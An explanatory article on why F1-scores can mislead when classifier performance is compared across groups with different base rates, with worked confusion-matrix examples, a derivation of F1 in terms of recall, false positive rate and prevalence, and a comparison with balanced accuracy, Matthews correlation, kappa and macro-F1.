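# Why F1-scores can mislead when groups with different base rates are compared

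## What is an F1-score, and how is it used to compare groups?

The F1-score is a number between 0 and 1 that summarises how well a classifier detects one kind of case. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as patients with and without a disease, or hateful and harmless posts. To compute the score, an evaluator runs the classifier on test cases whose true classes are known, then counts the hits, misses and false alarms and combines the three counts. A score of 1 means the classifier found every case it was meant to detect and raised no false alarms.

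Evaluators also use F1 to compare groups of people, such as women and men or different age bands. They compute a separate score for each group and often interpret a lower score as a sign of bias against that group. This conclusion can be wrong because F1 depends on how common positive cases are in each group, as well as on how often the classifier makes mistakes.

### The counts and the rates

The positive class is the outcome that the classifier has to detect, whether or not that outcome is good. In cancer screening, for example, the positive cases are the people with tumours. Most classifiers give each case a score, often an estimated probability that the case is positive, and flag every case whose score is above a fixed cut-off, called the threshold.

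Comparing the flags with the truth sorts the cases into four cells, which together form a confusion matrix. Take an invented Group A of 1,000 people, half of whom have a disease:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 400 true positives (TP) | 100 false negatives (FN) | 500 |
| Does not have it | 50 false positives (FP) | 450 true negatives (TN) | 500 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

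A false negative is a sick person the classifier missed, and a false positive is a healthy person it flagged. We can calculate four rates from the table.

| Rate | Meaning | Group A |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, or prevalence (π) | Share of the group that truly belongs to the positive class | 500 / 1,000 = 0.50 |
| Recall, or true positive rate (t) | Share of truly positive cases that the classifier flags | 400 / 500 = 0.80 |
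| False positive rate (f) | Share of truly negative cases that the classifier flags | 50 / 500 = 0.10 |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are truly positive | 400 / 450 = 0.889 |

Recall is calculated only from sick people, and the false positive rate only from healthy people. The false negative rate is the share of sick people the classifier misses, 1 − t, which is 0.20 here. The false negative and false positive rates are the classifier's error rates. The denominator of precision, by contrast, is everyone the classifier flagged, both sick and healthy.

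F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For Group A that gives 800 / 950, or 0.842. The size of the test set does not change the result if the proportions stay the same. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, a tutorial that uses invented scenarios, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) get the same precision and F1 from 10,000 cases with Group A's base rate and error rates.

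The ordinary average of Group A's precision and recall would be 0.844, so the choice of mean hardly matters here, but it does when precision and recall are far apart. If the classifier flagged only five people in Group A, all of them sick, precision would be 1 and recall would be 0.01. The ordinary average would still be about 0.5, while F1 would drop to 0.02.

F1 can also hide less extreme imbalances between precision and recall. *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) compares two hypothetical sets of results for the same 1,000 cases, 300 of them positive. One has a precision of 0.942 and a recall of 0.650, the other a precision of 0.654 and a recall of 0.933, and both have an F1 of 0.769. The first classifier misses 105 positive cases and raises 12 false alarms, while the second misses 20 and raises 148. That difference would matter to patients if these were medical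 tests. The review recommends always reporting precision and recall alongside F1.

Recall estimates the chance that the classifier flags a positive case, and precision estimates the chance that a flagged case is positive. Christen and colleagues also point out that F1, the harmonic mean of the two, does not estimate any probability. An F1 difference of 0.04 between two groups therefore does not mean that the classifier fails four more people in every hundred.

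All these figures except the base rate also depend on the threshold. Lowering it flags more people, so recall rises or stays level, and precision usually falls. In one scenario from Baygin and colleagues, with 2,000 test cases, lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.28 raised recall from 0.820 to 0.950 and cut precision from 0.603 to 0.353. F1 fell from 0.695 to 0.515, although each case's score stayed the same.

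### From document search to rare diseases

F1 began as a way to evaluate search systems. Van Rijsbergen (1979), in the chapter *Evaluation* of the textbook *Information Retrieval*, wanted a single number for how well a system retrieves relevant documents and leaves out the rest. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that are retrieved.

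Lower values of the resulting measure, E, are better, and F1 equals 1 − E for a user who cares equally about precision and recall. In that case, E is the number of documents that are either relevant or retrieved, but not both, divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. Group A has 500 sick people, 450 flagged people and 150 who belong to only one of those sets, so E is 150 / 950, or 0.158, and F1 is 0.842. A weight, β, lets users value recall more or less than precision, and the 1 in "F1" means that β = 1.

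The name "F-measure" came later, apparently from a mix-up with a different function F in Van Rijsbergen's book. Christen and colleagues credit the name to Chinchor's 1992 paper *MUC-4 Evaluation Metrics*, which set out the scoring for the fourth Message Understanding Conference, an evaluation of programs that extract information from text.

The F1 formula does not include true negatives. This makes sense for document search, where a true negative is an irrelevant document that the system did not return. A collection may hold millions of these, and adding a million more should not make the system look better. Baygin and colleagues show the effect in a classification task by holding the counts at 90 true positives, 10 false negatives and 10 false positives while increasing the true negatives from 0 to 10,000. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, rises from 0.818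 to 0.998, while F1 stays at 0.900. The false positive rate falls from 1 to about 0.001, so a classifier that flags every negative case can have the same F1 as one that flags about one in a thousand.

F1 became attractive for rare positive classes, where accuracy works poorly, because it leaves out true negatives. Another scenario in the tutorial has 10,000 cases, of which 100 are positive. A rule that never flags anyone has an accuracy of 0.990 because 9,900 cases are negative. A screening model that finds 80 of the 100 positive cases but raises 495 false alarms has an accuracy of only 0.949. Accuracy therefore ranks the useless rule above the screening model, while F1 ranks the model higher, with 0.237 against 0 for the rule.

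F1 then spread through text mining, computer vision and, more recently, medicine. Christen and colleagues found that the yearly number of Google Scholar matches for the F-measure grew about a hundredfold from 1980 to 2021. Since 2000, it has also become more common relative to the other performance measures they tracked. Many publications gave no reason for choosing it, or cited common practice in their field. Christen and colleagues consider it suitable only where the negative class is of no interest. Medical screening does not meet this condition, because it matters to healthy people that a test clears them.

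### Splitting an evaluation by group

A single score for a whole test set can hide poor performance on one group. Evaluators therefore split the test cases by sex, age, ethnicity or another attribute and compute the same metric for each group. This is called disaggregated evaluation. Differences between groups are then usually "taken as evidence of a fairness violation", according to *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025).

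A teaching page from Google gives a convincing example of comparing groups this way. An imaginary model looks for tumours in the records of 500 women and 500 men, with an overall precision of 0.800 and a recall of 0.727. Each group contains 11 people with tumours. Among the women, the model finds 10 of the 11 and raises one false alarm. Among the men, it finds 6 and raises three. The page compares precision and recall, but the same counts give an F1 of 0.909 for women and 0.600 for men. The page concludes that splitting the results by sex exposes bias in the model's predictions, and for these counts the gap does reflect the model's errors, since tumours are equally common in both groups.

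Published evaluations also compare groups on F1. In *FUSION-AD*, Iqbal, Arif and colleagues (2026) developed a system that predicts Alzheimer's disease from clinical and lifestyle data. They used 2,149 synthetic patient records, held back about 215 for testing and set the threshold at 0.50. Overall F1 was 0.88. To check fairness, they compared patients by sex, age band, ethnicity and education level, and reported the largest difference on each metric. It was 0.04 for F1, 0.05 for recall and 0.03 for AUROC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one.

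In this study, Iqbal and colleagues instead treat small gaps as support for a claim of fairness. They describe the results as "a more direct quantitative basis for fairness claims" than overall performance figures. They also list the largest F1 gaps for two competing models, 0.04 and 0.05, which encourages readers to rank the models by a difference of 0.01.

In *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me*, López, Delgado-Santos and colleagues (2026) define unequal performance as a gap in F1. They study a small speech model that listens for the Spanish-language wake-up phrase "OK Aura". Their "Predictive Disparity" is the largest difference in F1 between any two groups of speakers, which they report as bias in predictions. For the baseline model, it was 0.0038 between the sexes, 0.0129 between age groups and 0.0092 between regional accents. They then judged several training methods by how much each one reduced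 these gaps, so the F1 gap affected which version looked fairest.

### Error rates and base rates

An F1 gap between two groups can arise because the model makes errors at different rates in each group or because the groups contain different shares of positives. An evaluator has to check these causes separately. Recall and the false positive rate show whether the model misses more of the sick or flags more of the healthy in one group. The base rate is the share of positives in a group, and the evaluator can calculate it from the test labels before running any model.

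Base rates often differ for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Pfohl and colleagues give the example of health data, where unequal exposure to the social conditions that affect health leads to different rates of disease across racial and ethnic groups. Under what they call label shift, the base rate differs between groups, but the data for sick people look the same across groups, as do the data for healthy people. Under presentation shift, the base rates match, but the same condition appears differently in the data for different groups, so a model may detect it less well in one of them. Real data can combine the two.

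In the tumour example, the base rate is 11 in 500 for both women and men, so it cannot explain any gap in F1-score between them. The Alzheimer's study is harder to interpret because its fairness results list the gaps without the share of Alzheimer's cases in each group. Alzheimer's becomes more common with age, so base rates may well differ between age bands, though synthetic records need not follow the real pattern. A reader therefore cannot tell how much of the 0.04 gap, if any, comes from unequal errors.

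Even when base rates match, F1 does not distinguish false accepts, when the device wakes without the phrase, from false rejects, when it ignores a speaker who said it. López and colleagues list the failure to separate these errors among the limitations of their study. The two errors have different consequences, since a false reject forces the speaker to repeat the command.

The concern about base rates is as old as the measure. Van Rijsbergen noted that when two search systems work on different document collections, an evaluator can still use such measures to see which one satisfies its users more. But he wrote that a direct comparison of how effectively the systems retrieve documents has to allow for the share of relevant documents in each collection.

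## Why does F1 change when only the base rate changes?

When healthy people greatly outnumber sick people in a group, the same false positive rate produces more false alarms for every correct flag. This lowers F1, even though the classifier is no more likely to misclassify a sick person or a healthy person. An evaluator can calculate the size of the effect from recall, the false positive rate and the base rate.

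### Deriving the formula

Take a group of n people with base rate π, so that πn of them belong to the positive class and (1 − π)n do not. A classifier with recall t and false positive rate f then produces these counts:

- true positives: TP = tπn
- false negatives: FN = (1 − t)πn
- false positives: FP = f(1 − π)n

Putting them into F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) cancels n, because every term contains it:

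F1 = 2tπ / (2tπ + f(1 − π) + (1 − t)π)

In the denominator, 2tπ and (1 − t)π add up to (1 + t)π. Dividing the top and bottom by π gives the final form:

F1 = 2t / (1 + t + f(1 − π)/π)

*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (Li, 2024) derives an equivalent formula in much the same way. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (Balayla, 2021) instead uses Bayes' theorem to express precision in terms of recall, the false positive rate and the base rate, then takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Both methods give the same F1 values.

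The base rate enters the formula only through (1 − π)/π, the number of negatives per positive. A group with a base rate of 0.5 has one healthy person for every sick person, and a group with a base rate of 0.1 has nine. The formula multiplies each group's false positive rate by this number, so a false positive rate of 0.10 counts nine times as much in the second group.

This is true of any confusion matrix, however the classifier works. We need an assumption only when we ask what F1 would be at a different base rate with t and f unchanged. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) writes the F-measure in a form that makes the assumption easy to see. At a given threshold, recall depends only on the distribution of positive cases' scores, and the false positive rate only on that of negative cases' scores. Under label shift, a single threshold therefore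 gives every group the same t and f, and only the number of negatives per positive differs.

### Two groups with identical error rates

Group A, with 500 sick people among 1,000, had a recall of 0.80, a false positive rate of 0.10 and an F1 of 0.842. Now take a Group B of the same size, in which only 100 people have the disease. The classifier has exactly the same error rates as before:

| Group B | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
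|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 80 (TP) | 20 (FN) | 100 |
| Does not have it | 90 (FP) | 810 (TN) | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Recall is 80 / 100 and the false positive rate is 90 / 900, so a sick person has the same chance of detection in both groups, and a healthy person has the same chance of a false alarm. But precision is now 80 / 170, or 0.471, compared with 0.889 in Group A. F1 is 160 / 270, or 0.593.

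The formula shows where the difference comes from:

- Group A: F1 = 1.6 / (1.8 + 0.10 × 1) = 1.6 / 1.9 = 0.842
- Group B: F1 = 1.6 / (1.8 + 0.10 × 9) = 1.6 / 2.7 = 0.593

To lower Group A's F1 by the same 0.25, to 0.593, at its own base rate and false positive rate, recall would have to drop from 0.80 to 0.46, which means missing more than half of the sick people. A reader who saw only the two F1-scores and assumed that the groups were otherwise alike might infer that recall was similarly low in Group B.

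Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, illustrate the same mechanism by removing a random half of the positive cases from a test set. Doing this to Group A leaves 250 sick people, of whom the classifier flags 200, and the same 50 false alarms. The classifier and the healthy people are unchanged, and recall and the false positive rate stay the same, but precision and F1 both drop to 0.800.

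A gap in F1 can also remain after the error rates have been deliberately matched. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of two groups with base rates of 0.50 and 0.30. With the same threshold for both, their false positive rates are 0.267 and 0.093, and their false negative rates are 0.282 and 0.526. Lowering the threshold for the second group changes its false positive rate to 0.269 and its false negative rate to 0.266, close to those of the first. The formula then gives an F1 of 0.72 for the first group and 0.62 for the second, although recall is now slightly higher in the second.

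The lower score reflects a real difference for a doctor who has to follow up the flags, because 90 of the 170 people flagged in Group B are healthy. Siblini and colleagues accept that some applications call for a metric that depends on the base rate, since the base rate partly determines how hard a dataset is to classify. Li is more critical, arguing that if a metric varies closely with the base rate, its values are an artefact of the metric and no longer measure the model's own performance.

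The more useful view depends on the question. A hospital that has to book follow-up tests needs to know how many flagged people in each group will be healthy. Someone who wants to know whether the classifier makes mistakes more often on Group B needs the error rates, which are equal here.

### How far the base rate can move F1

The table keeps recall at 0.80 and the false positive rate at 0.10 and changes only the base rate. Baygin and colleagues use the same rates in one scenario, with base rates from 0.5 down to 0.001.

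| Base rate | Negatives per positive | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.986 | 0.883 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.889 | 0.842 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.667 | 0.727 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.471 | 0.593 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.296 | 0.432 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.075 | 0.137 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 0.008 | 0.016 |

As the base rate approaches 0, the number of negatives per positive grows without limit, so F1 tends to 0 for any classifier with a false positive rate above 0, however good its recall. As the base rate approaches 1, there are hardly any healthy people to flag by mistake, so precision tends to 1 and F1 tends to 2t / (1 + t), where t is recall. For a recall of 0.80, that limit is 0.889.

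If the classifier never flags a healthy person, f is 0 and the last term of the formula disappears. F1 then equals 2t / (1 + t) at every base rate, so two groups can differ in F1 only if they differ in recall.

Between these limits, F1 always rises with the base rate if t and f are both above 0. So if two groups have the same error rates, the one with the rarer positive class gets the lower F1. The size of the gap depends heavily on the false positive rate. At a recall of 0.80, the F1 gap between base rates of 0.5 and 0.1 is 0.04 if f is 0.01, 0.25 if f is 0.10 and 0.41 if f is 0.30.

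The distortion is also much stronger when positives are rare. With the error rates in the table, moving the base rate from 0.50 to 0.51 raises F1 by less than 0.002. Moving it from 0.01 to 0.02 raises F1 from 0.137 to 0.239, because it roughly halves the number of negatives per positive. In screening, a small difference in disease rates between two groups may therefore change F1 a lot if the disease is rare, but hardly at all if it is common.

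Balayla proposes dividing base rates at a "prevalence threshold", the base rate at which the curve of precision against base rate bends most sharply. The threshold equals √f / (√t + √f), which is 0.26 for Groups A and B. As the base rate rises from the threshold to 1, F1 rises only from 0.768 to 0.889, but below the threshold it can fall to 0. Balayla proves that F1 at a base rate of 1 is never more than 1.5 times F1 at the threshold, whatever the error rates. Group A's base rate is above the threshold and Group B's is below it. Two groups with base rates well above the threshold can still differ in F1 because of their base rates, but by much less.

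The same problem affects comparisons between labels within one dataset. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) match features inside a language model to topics by measuring how well each feature detects each of the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts. Some tags are far more common than others, so the scale of F1 varies from tag to tag, and Jørgensen and Hansen consider the ordinary score unreliable for comparing matches. In their version of the formula, the ratio of negatives to positives again multiplies the false positive rate.

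### Equal scores from unequal errors

Base rates can also hide a difference in errors. Suppose that recall in Group B is still 0.80 and an evaluator finds that its F1 is 0.842, the same as Group A's. The formula gives equal scores only if f × 9 in Group B equals 0.10 × 1 in Group A, so Group B's false positive rate must be 0.011. In counts, the classifier now wrongly flags 10 of the 900 healthy people in Group B:

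| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 80 |
| False negatives | 100 | 20 |
| False positives | 50 | 10 |
| True negatives | 450 | 890 |
| Recall | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Precision | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| F1 | 0.842 | 0.842 |
| False positive rate | 0.100 | 0.011 |

A healthy person in Group A is nine times as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy person in Group B. Reporting precision and recall alongside F1, which is usually good advice, would not reveal this difference, because the two groups also have the same precision and recall.

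The algebra behind this case is well known from research on fairness in criminal justice. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that the four rates always satisfy the following equation:

f = π/(1 − π) × (1 − precision)/precision × t

If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. Chouldechova applied this result to COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. In data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants reoffended, against 39% of white defendants. With equal precision and recall, these base rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Higher recall for Black defendants also contributed to the actual imbalance. But because base rates differed and precision was roughly equal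 at the usual cut-offs, some difference in error rates was unavoidable.

F1 can rank two groups in the opposite order from their error rates. Suppose an improved classifier halves both error rates in Group B, so that it misses 10% of the sick people and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones. Group B's F1 rises to 0.766, which is still below Group A's 0.842, even though both error rates are twice as high in Group A. If the original classifier instead found every sick person in Group B but still flagged 10% of the healthy people, Group B's F1 would be only 0.690, still below Group A's.

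The trade-off F1 makes between false positives and missed positives depends on the base rate. *Never mind the metrics -- what about the uncertainty?* (2022) shows that on a graph with recall on the vertical axis and the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, all points with the same F1 form a straight line whose slope depends on the base rate. To keep F1 at 0.842 when the false positive rate rises by one percentage point, recall must rise by about 0.7 points in Group A and about 6.5 points in Group B.

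This shifting trade-off can change which of two classifiers looks better. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two automated "judges", classifiers that check the responses of language models for safety violations. The test set has 1,000 responses, of which 83 are violations. The first judge has a recall of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.15, and the second has 0.57 and 0.08. The counts give an F1 of 0.45 for the first judge and 0.47 for the second. With the same error rates and a base rate of 0.5, the first judge would have an F1 of 0.80 and the second 0.69. The order switches at a base rate of about 0.115, so with the same error rates the second judge would look better in a group with a lower base rate than that, and the first in a group with a higher one.

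### Swapping the positive class

The comparison so far has treated sick people as the positive class. The same classifier also identifies healthy people, and an evaluator could just as well compute F1 for them. The true negatives then take the place of the true positives:

F1 for the negative class = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

The F1-score for the healthy class is 900 / 1,050, or 0.857, in Group A and 1,620 / 1,730, or 0.936, in Group B. Group A was ahead by 0.25 on the sick, but Group B is ahead by 0.08 on the healthy, even though the predictions are the same. Healthy people are nine times as common as sick people in Group B, so mistakes about the sick have little effect on its score. The earlier rule still holds, because healthy people make up a smaller share of Group A than of Group B, and Group A gets the lower score.

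Swapping which class is treated as positive can also change a single F1-score a lot. Baygin and colleagues use a table with 40 true positives, 10 false negatives, 20 false positives and 930 true negatives. F1 is 0.727 when the rare class is positive and 0.984 when the common class is positive.

Most people would choose the sick as the positive class when classifying a disease, but other tasks offer no obvious choice. Collot and colleagues point out that an evaluator of language models can define either "violating" or "safe" responses as positive, and object to a metric that depends on such an arbitrary decision. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) describes F1's unequal treatment of the two classes as a problem wherever both kinds of error are serious, as when tumours are classified as benign or malignant. When groups are compared, the choice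 of positive class can determine which group appears to be at a disadvantage, so a table of F1-scores by group is hard to interpret unless it names that class.

### The score for flagging everyone

Without some idea of what a useless classifier would score, an F1 of 0.593 is difficult to judge. The simplest useless rule flags everyone. Its recall is 1 because it misses nobody, and its false positive rate is also 1. Putting t = 1 and f = 1 into the formula gives:

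F1 = 2 / (2 + (1 − π)/π) = 2π / (1 + π)

The rule scores 0.667 in Group A and 0.182 in Group B. This F1 gap of 0.485 is almost twice the real classifier's, even though the rule uses no information about either group.

A classifier with no information also maximizes its expected F1 by flagging everyone. Lipton and colleagues prove this using a classifier that gives every case the same score, so it can only choose how many people to flag. If it flags a random share q of a group with base rate π, its expected F1 is 2qπ / (π + q), which increases with q and is highest at q = 1. They consider this behaviour undesirable because the positive class is usually rare and flagging everyone would be of little use.

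Other random rules give lower scores, which also depend on the base rate. *MoVa* (2025), a paper on detecting moral values in text, uses a rule that flags cases at random as often as positives occur, and shows that the rule's precision, recall and F1 all equal the base rate. In a task where 19% of the texts are labelled "liberty", this rule would have an F1 of 0.19, while flagging every text would give 0.32.

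| Rule | F1 in Group A | F1 in Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag at random, as often as positives occur | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| Flag half the group at random | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| Flag everyone | 0.667 | 0.182 |
| The classifier (t = 0.80, f = 0.10) | 0.842 | 0.593 |

The same F1 therefore means different things in the two groups. An F1 of 0.593 is more than three times what flagging everyone would achieve in Group B, but lower than flagging everyone would achieve in Group A.

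Public datasets vary just as widely. *The Dutch Draw* (Van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) proposes the best expected score of a random rule as a minimum standard for any new model. For F1, this is again the score for flagging everyone. Across eight datasets, it ranges from 0.209 for predicting the success of bank marketing, where 12% of cases are positive, to 0.629 for diagnosing heart disease, where 46% are. An F1 of 0.60 would be nearly three times the minimum for bank marketing but below the minimum for heart disease.

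On the heart disease data, two standard methods with default settings, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour model, scored below the minimum on the F-measure. The test set held only about 30 patients, so the low scores may be partly due to chance. Van de Bijl and colleagues treat such a result as a warning that a model may have learned little from its data.

Subtracting the F1-score for flagging everyone does not correct for the base rate. It leaves 0.175 for Group A and 0.411 for Group B, so the gap changes direction even though the error rates are identical. Dividing each remainder by the difference between a perfect score of 1 and that group's score for flagging everyone brings the groups closer, at 0.526 and 0.502, but not equal. Identical error rates give identical F1-scores only when the evaluator uses the same base rate in the formula for both groups.

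## Which other metrics depend on the base rate?

Groups A and B have the same recall and the same false positive rate, so any metric that differs between them must depend on the base rate. The table compares the most common metrics. In the last column, the error rates stay the same but the base rate drops to 0.001, as in one of Baygin and colleagues' scenarios.

| Metric | Group A (base rate 0.5) | Group B (base rate 0.1) | Base rate 0.001 |
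|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| False positive rate | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Youden's J | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Accuracy | 0.850 | 0.890 | 0.900 |
| Precision | 0.889 | 0.471 | 0.008 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.818 | 0.976 | 0.9998 |
| F1 | 0.842 | 0.593 | 0.016 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.850 | 0.765 | 0.482 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.704 | 0.559 | 0.074 |
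| Cohen's kappa | 0.700 | 0.534 | 0.014 |

The first four metrics are the same in every column. The others all change, and not always in the same direction. The classifier's accuracy is 0.04 higher on Group B, but its F1 is 0.25 higher on Group A. As positives become very rare, F1 falls to 0.016 and the Matthews correlation to 0.074, while accuracy rises to 0.900.

Some less common metrics also depend on the base rate, while others don't. Baygin and colleagues work through 22 metrics using Group B's exact counts and find that 11 of them change when only the base rate changes.

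### A test for dependence on the base rate

Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, gives a formal version of this comparison. Take a confusion matrix m with one column for each true class, and multiply each column by a positive number of your choice. This makes some classes more common and others rarer, but leaves the proportions of right and wrong predictions within each class as they were. A metric has the property of prevalence invariance if no such rescaling changes its value:

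metric(mλ) = metric(mλ′)

Here λ and λ′ are any two diagonal matrices whose diagonal entries, the multipliers, are positive. Group B is Group A rescaled this way. Multiplying Group A's counts of sick people by 0.2 turns 400 and 100 into 80 and 20, and multiplying its counts of healthy people by 1.8 turns 50 and 450 into 90 and 810.

Opitz tests accuracy, macro recall, macro precision, two versions of macro-F1, weighted F1, Cohen's kappa and the Matthews correlation. Only macro recall passes, along with variants that average the recalls in a different way. Macro recall is the plain average of the recall for each class. With two classes, it is the same as balanced accuracy:

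Balanced accuracy = (t + (1 − f)) / 2

The term 1 − f is the specificity, the share of healthy people whom the classifier correctly leaves unflagged. Each half of the formula uses people from one class only, so the number of people in the other class cannot affect it. Youden's J uses the same two rates on a scale where 0 means no better than chance:

J = t − f = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

Collot and colleagues show that J also has a practical meaning. The classifier flags a share tπ + f(1 − π) of any group, so the difference between the shares it flags in two groups is J times the difference between their base rates. The base rates of Groups A and B differ by 40 percentage points. The classifier flags 45% of Group A and 17% of Group B, a difference of 28 points, or 0.70 × 40.

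In their introduction, Collot and colleagues list recall among the metrics that depend on the base rate. This is a slip, since they treat recall as independent of the base rate in their analysis of macro-F1.

### Accuracy and the predictive values

Accuracy combines the same two rates as balanced accuracy, but weights them by the size of each class:

Accuracy = tπ + (1 − f)(1 − π)

Accuracy weights recall and specificity equally in Group A, but gives specificity 90% of the weight in Group B. The classifier's specificity (0.90) is higher than its recall (0.80), so its accuracy rises as the disease becomes rarer. If recall were 0.90 and specificity 0.80, accuracy would instead fall from 0.85 in Group A to 0.81 in Group B. Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024), in *Mind your prevalence!*, point out that the base rate has no effect on accuracy when recall and specificity are equal. They also show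 that balanced accuracy is the accuracy the classifier would have at a base rate of 0.5.

The direction of an accuracy gap between groups depends on whether the classifier is more accurate on positives or negatives. The direction of an F1 gap is more predictable, because at fixed error rates F1 can only fall as positives become rarer.

Precision and negative predictive value depend on the base rate for a different reason. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who are healthy. Its denominator mixes the two classes, as precision's does:

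Precision = 1 / (1 + (f / t) × (1 − π)/π)

Negative predictive value = 1 / (1 + ((1 − t) / (1 − f)) × π/(1 − π))

The base rate is inverted in the second formula, so the two metrics move in opposite directions as it changes. Flagged people are less likely to be sick in Group B than in Group A, and so are unflagged people, of whom 2.4% are sick in Group B and 18.2% in Group A. An evaluator could therefore make Group B look badly served by reporting only precision, or well served by reporting only negative predictive value.

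Metrics computed from precision also depend on the base rate. One is the Jaccard index, TP / (TP + FP + FN), which computer vision researchers call intersection over union. It is 0.727 in Group A and 0.421 in Group B.

### Matthews correlation and Cohen's kappa

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the true classes and the predictions, with both coded as 0 or 1. Many guides recommend it for data in which one class is rare. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, is typical. It warns that precision, negative predictive value, accuracy and F1 depend on prevalence, but presents the Matthews correlation as a robust way to deal with class imbalance.

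The coefficient does have one advantage over F1. It stays the same when the evaluator swaps the positive and negative classes. In the table where Baygin and colleagues found that F1 jumped from 0.727 to 0.984 after such a swap, the Matthews correlation was 0.715 both times. But a metric can treat the two classes alike and still depend on how common they are. Guesné and colleagues rewrite the coefficient in terms of the error rates and the base rate:

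Matthews correlation = J / √([t + f(1 − π)/π] × [(1 − f) + (1 − t)π/(1 − π)])

The numerator is Youden's J, which does not depend on the base rate, but the denominator does. If the classifier makes both false positives and false negatives, one of the two brackets grows without limit as the base rate approaches 0 or 1, so the coefficient approaches 0. With a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10, the coefficient is close to its highest value at Group A's base rate.

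A change in the base rate can lower the Matthews correlation even when recall and specificity both improve. Guesné and colleagues, who work with models that predict the biological activity of chemicals from their structure, give an invented example. They test a model on 2,000 chemicals and then drop the half on which it is least suited to make predictions. Recall rises from 0.68 to 0.71 and specificity from 0.85 to 0.89, but the Matthews correlation falls from 0.520 to 0.377 because the share of positives rises from 0.60 to 0.90.

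Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, still prefer the coefficient to balanced accuracy and J. A high value requires good precision and negative predictive value as well as good recall and specificity, so it is hard to get one by accident. Li objects that precision and negative predictive value are not properties of the model, and that a good model need not score highly on them. For a single test set, the choice depends partly on what the evaluator wants to reward. Li's objection is decisive, however, if the question is whether the model makes errors more often in one of two groups with different base rates.

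Cohen's kappa began as a measure of how far two people agree when they sort the same items. It compares accuracy with pₑ, the agreement one would expect by chance given how often each class occurs and how often the classifier predicts it:

Kappa = (accuracy − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

When most people are healthy and the classifier labels most people healthy, its labels will often be right by chance. Kappa discounts this expected agreement, which is 0.500 in Group A and 0.764 in Group B, so Group B has the lower kappa despite its higher accuracy. Baygin and colleagues give a more extreme example, with two sets of 100 cases and an accuracy of 0.85 in each. Kappa is 0.700 in the set where the classes are about equally common and 0.318 in the set where 85 cases are positive.

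### Macro, micro and weighted F1

Many classifiers choose between more than two classes, such as positive, neutral and negative reviews. The evaluator can then treat each class in turn as the positive one, with all the others as negative, and compute an F1-score for each. There are three common ways to combine them:

- Macro-F1 is the plain average of the class scores.
- Weighted F1 is their average weighted by the share of cases in each class.
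- Micro-F1 adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all classes and puts the totals into the F1 formula.

If every case has exactly one true class and one predicted class, micro-F1 equals accuracy. Each mistake is a false negative for the true class and a false positive for the predicted one, so the two totals are equal. The formula then reduces to correct predictions divided by all predictions.

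Micro-, weighted and macro-F1 can differ widely on the same predictions. Baygin and colleagues calculate all three for 1,000 cases in classes of 800, 150 and 50, with class F1-scores of 0.944, 0.733 and 0.444. Micro-F1 is 0.890 and weighted F1 is 0.888, because the largest class dominates both. Macro-F1 is only 0.707, because the smallest class counts as much as the largest.

Researchers often choose macro-F1 for this reason. Opitz collected typical justifications, such as that the labels are imbalanced or that all classes should have equal weight. But equal weights do not make the average independent of the class shares, because each class's F1 still depends on them. A class's false positives come from the other classes, so its F1 can change when another class becomes more common, even if the classifier handles cases from each class as before.

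Macro-F1, the average of F1 for the sick and F1 for the healthy, is 0.850 in Group A and 0.765 in Group B. This gap is smaller than the gap in F1 for the sick alone. Weighted F1 is 0.850 in Group A and 0.902 in Group B, so Group B now scores higher. Weighting adds a second distortion because each group's average uses that group's own class shares as weights.

Macro-F1 is also misleading in Collot and colleagues' comparison of two automated judges. The judge with the higher recall scored 0.68, and the other scored 0.71. If the classes had been equally common and each judge's error rates had stayed the same, the scores would have been about 0.80 and 0.74, reversing the ranking.

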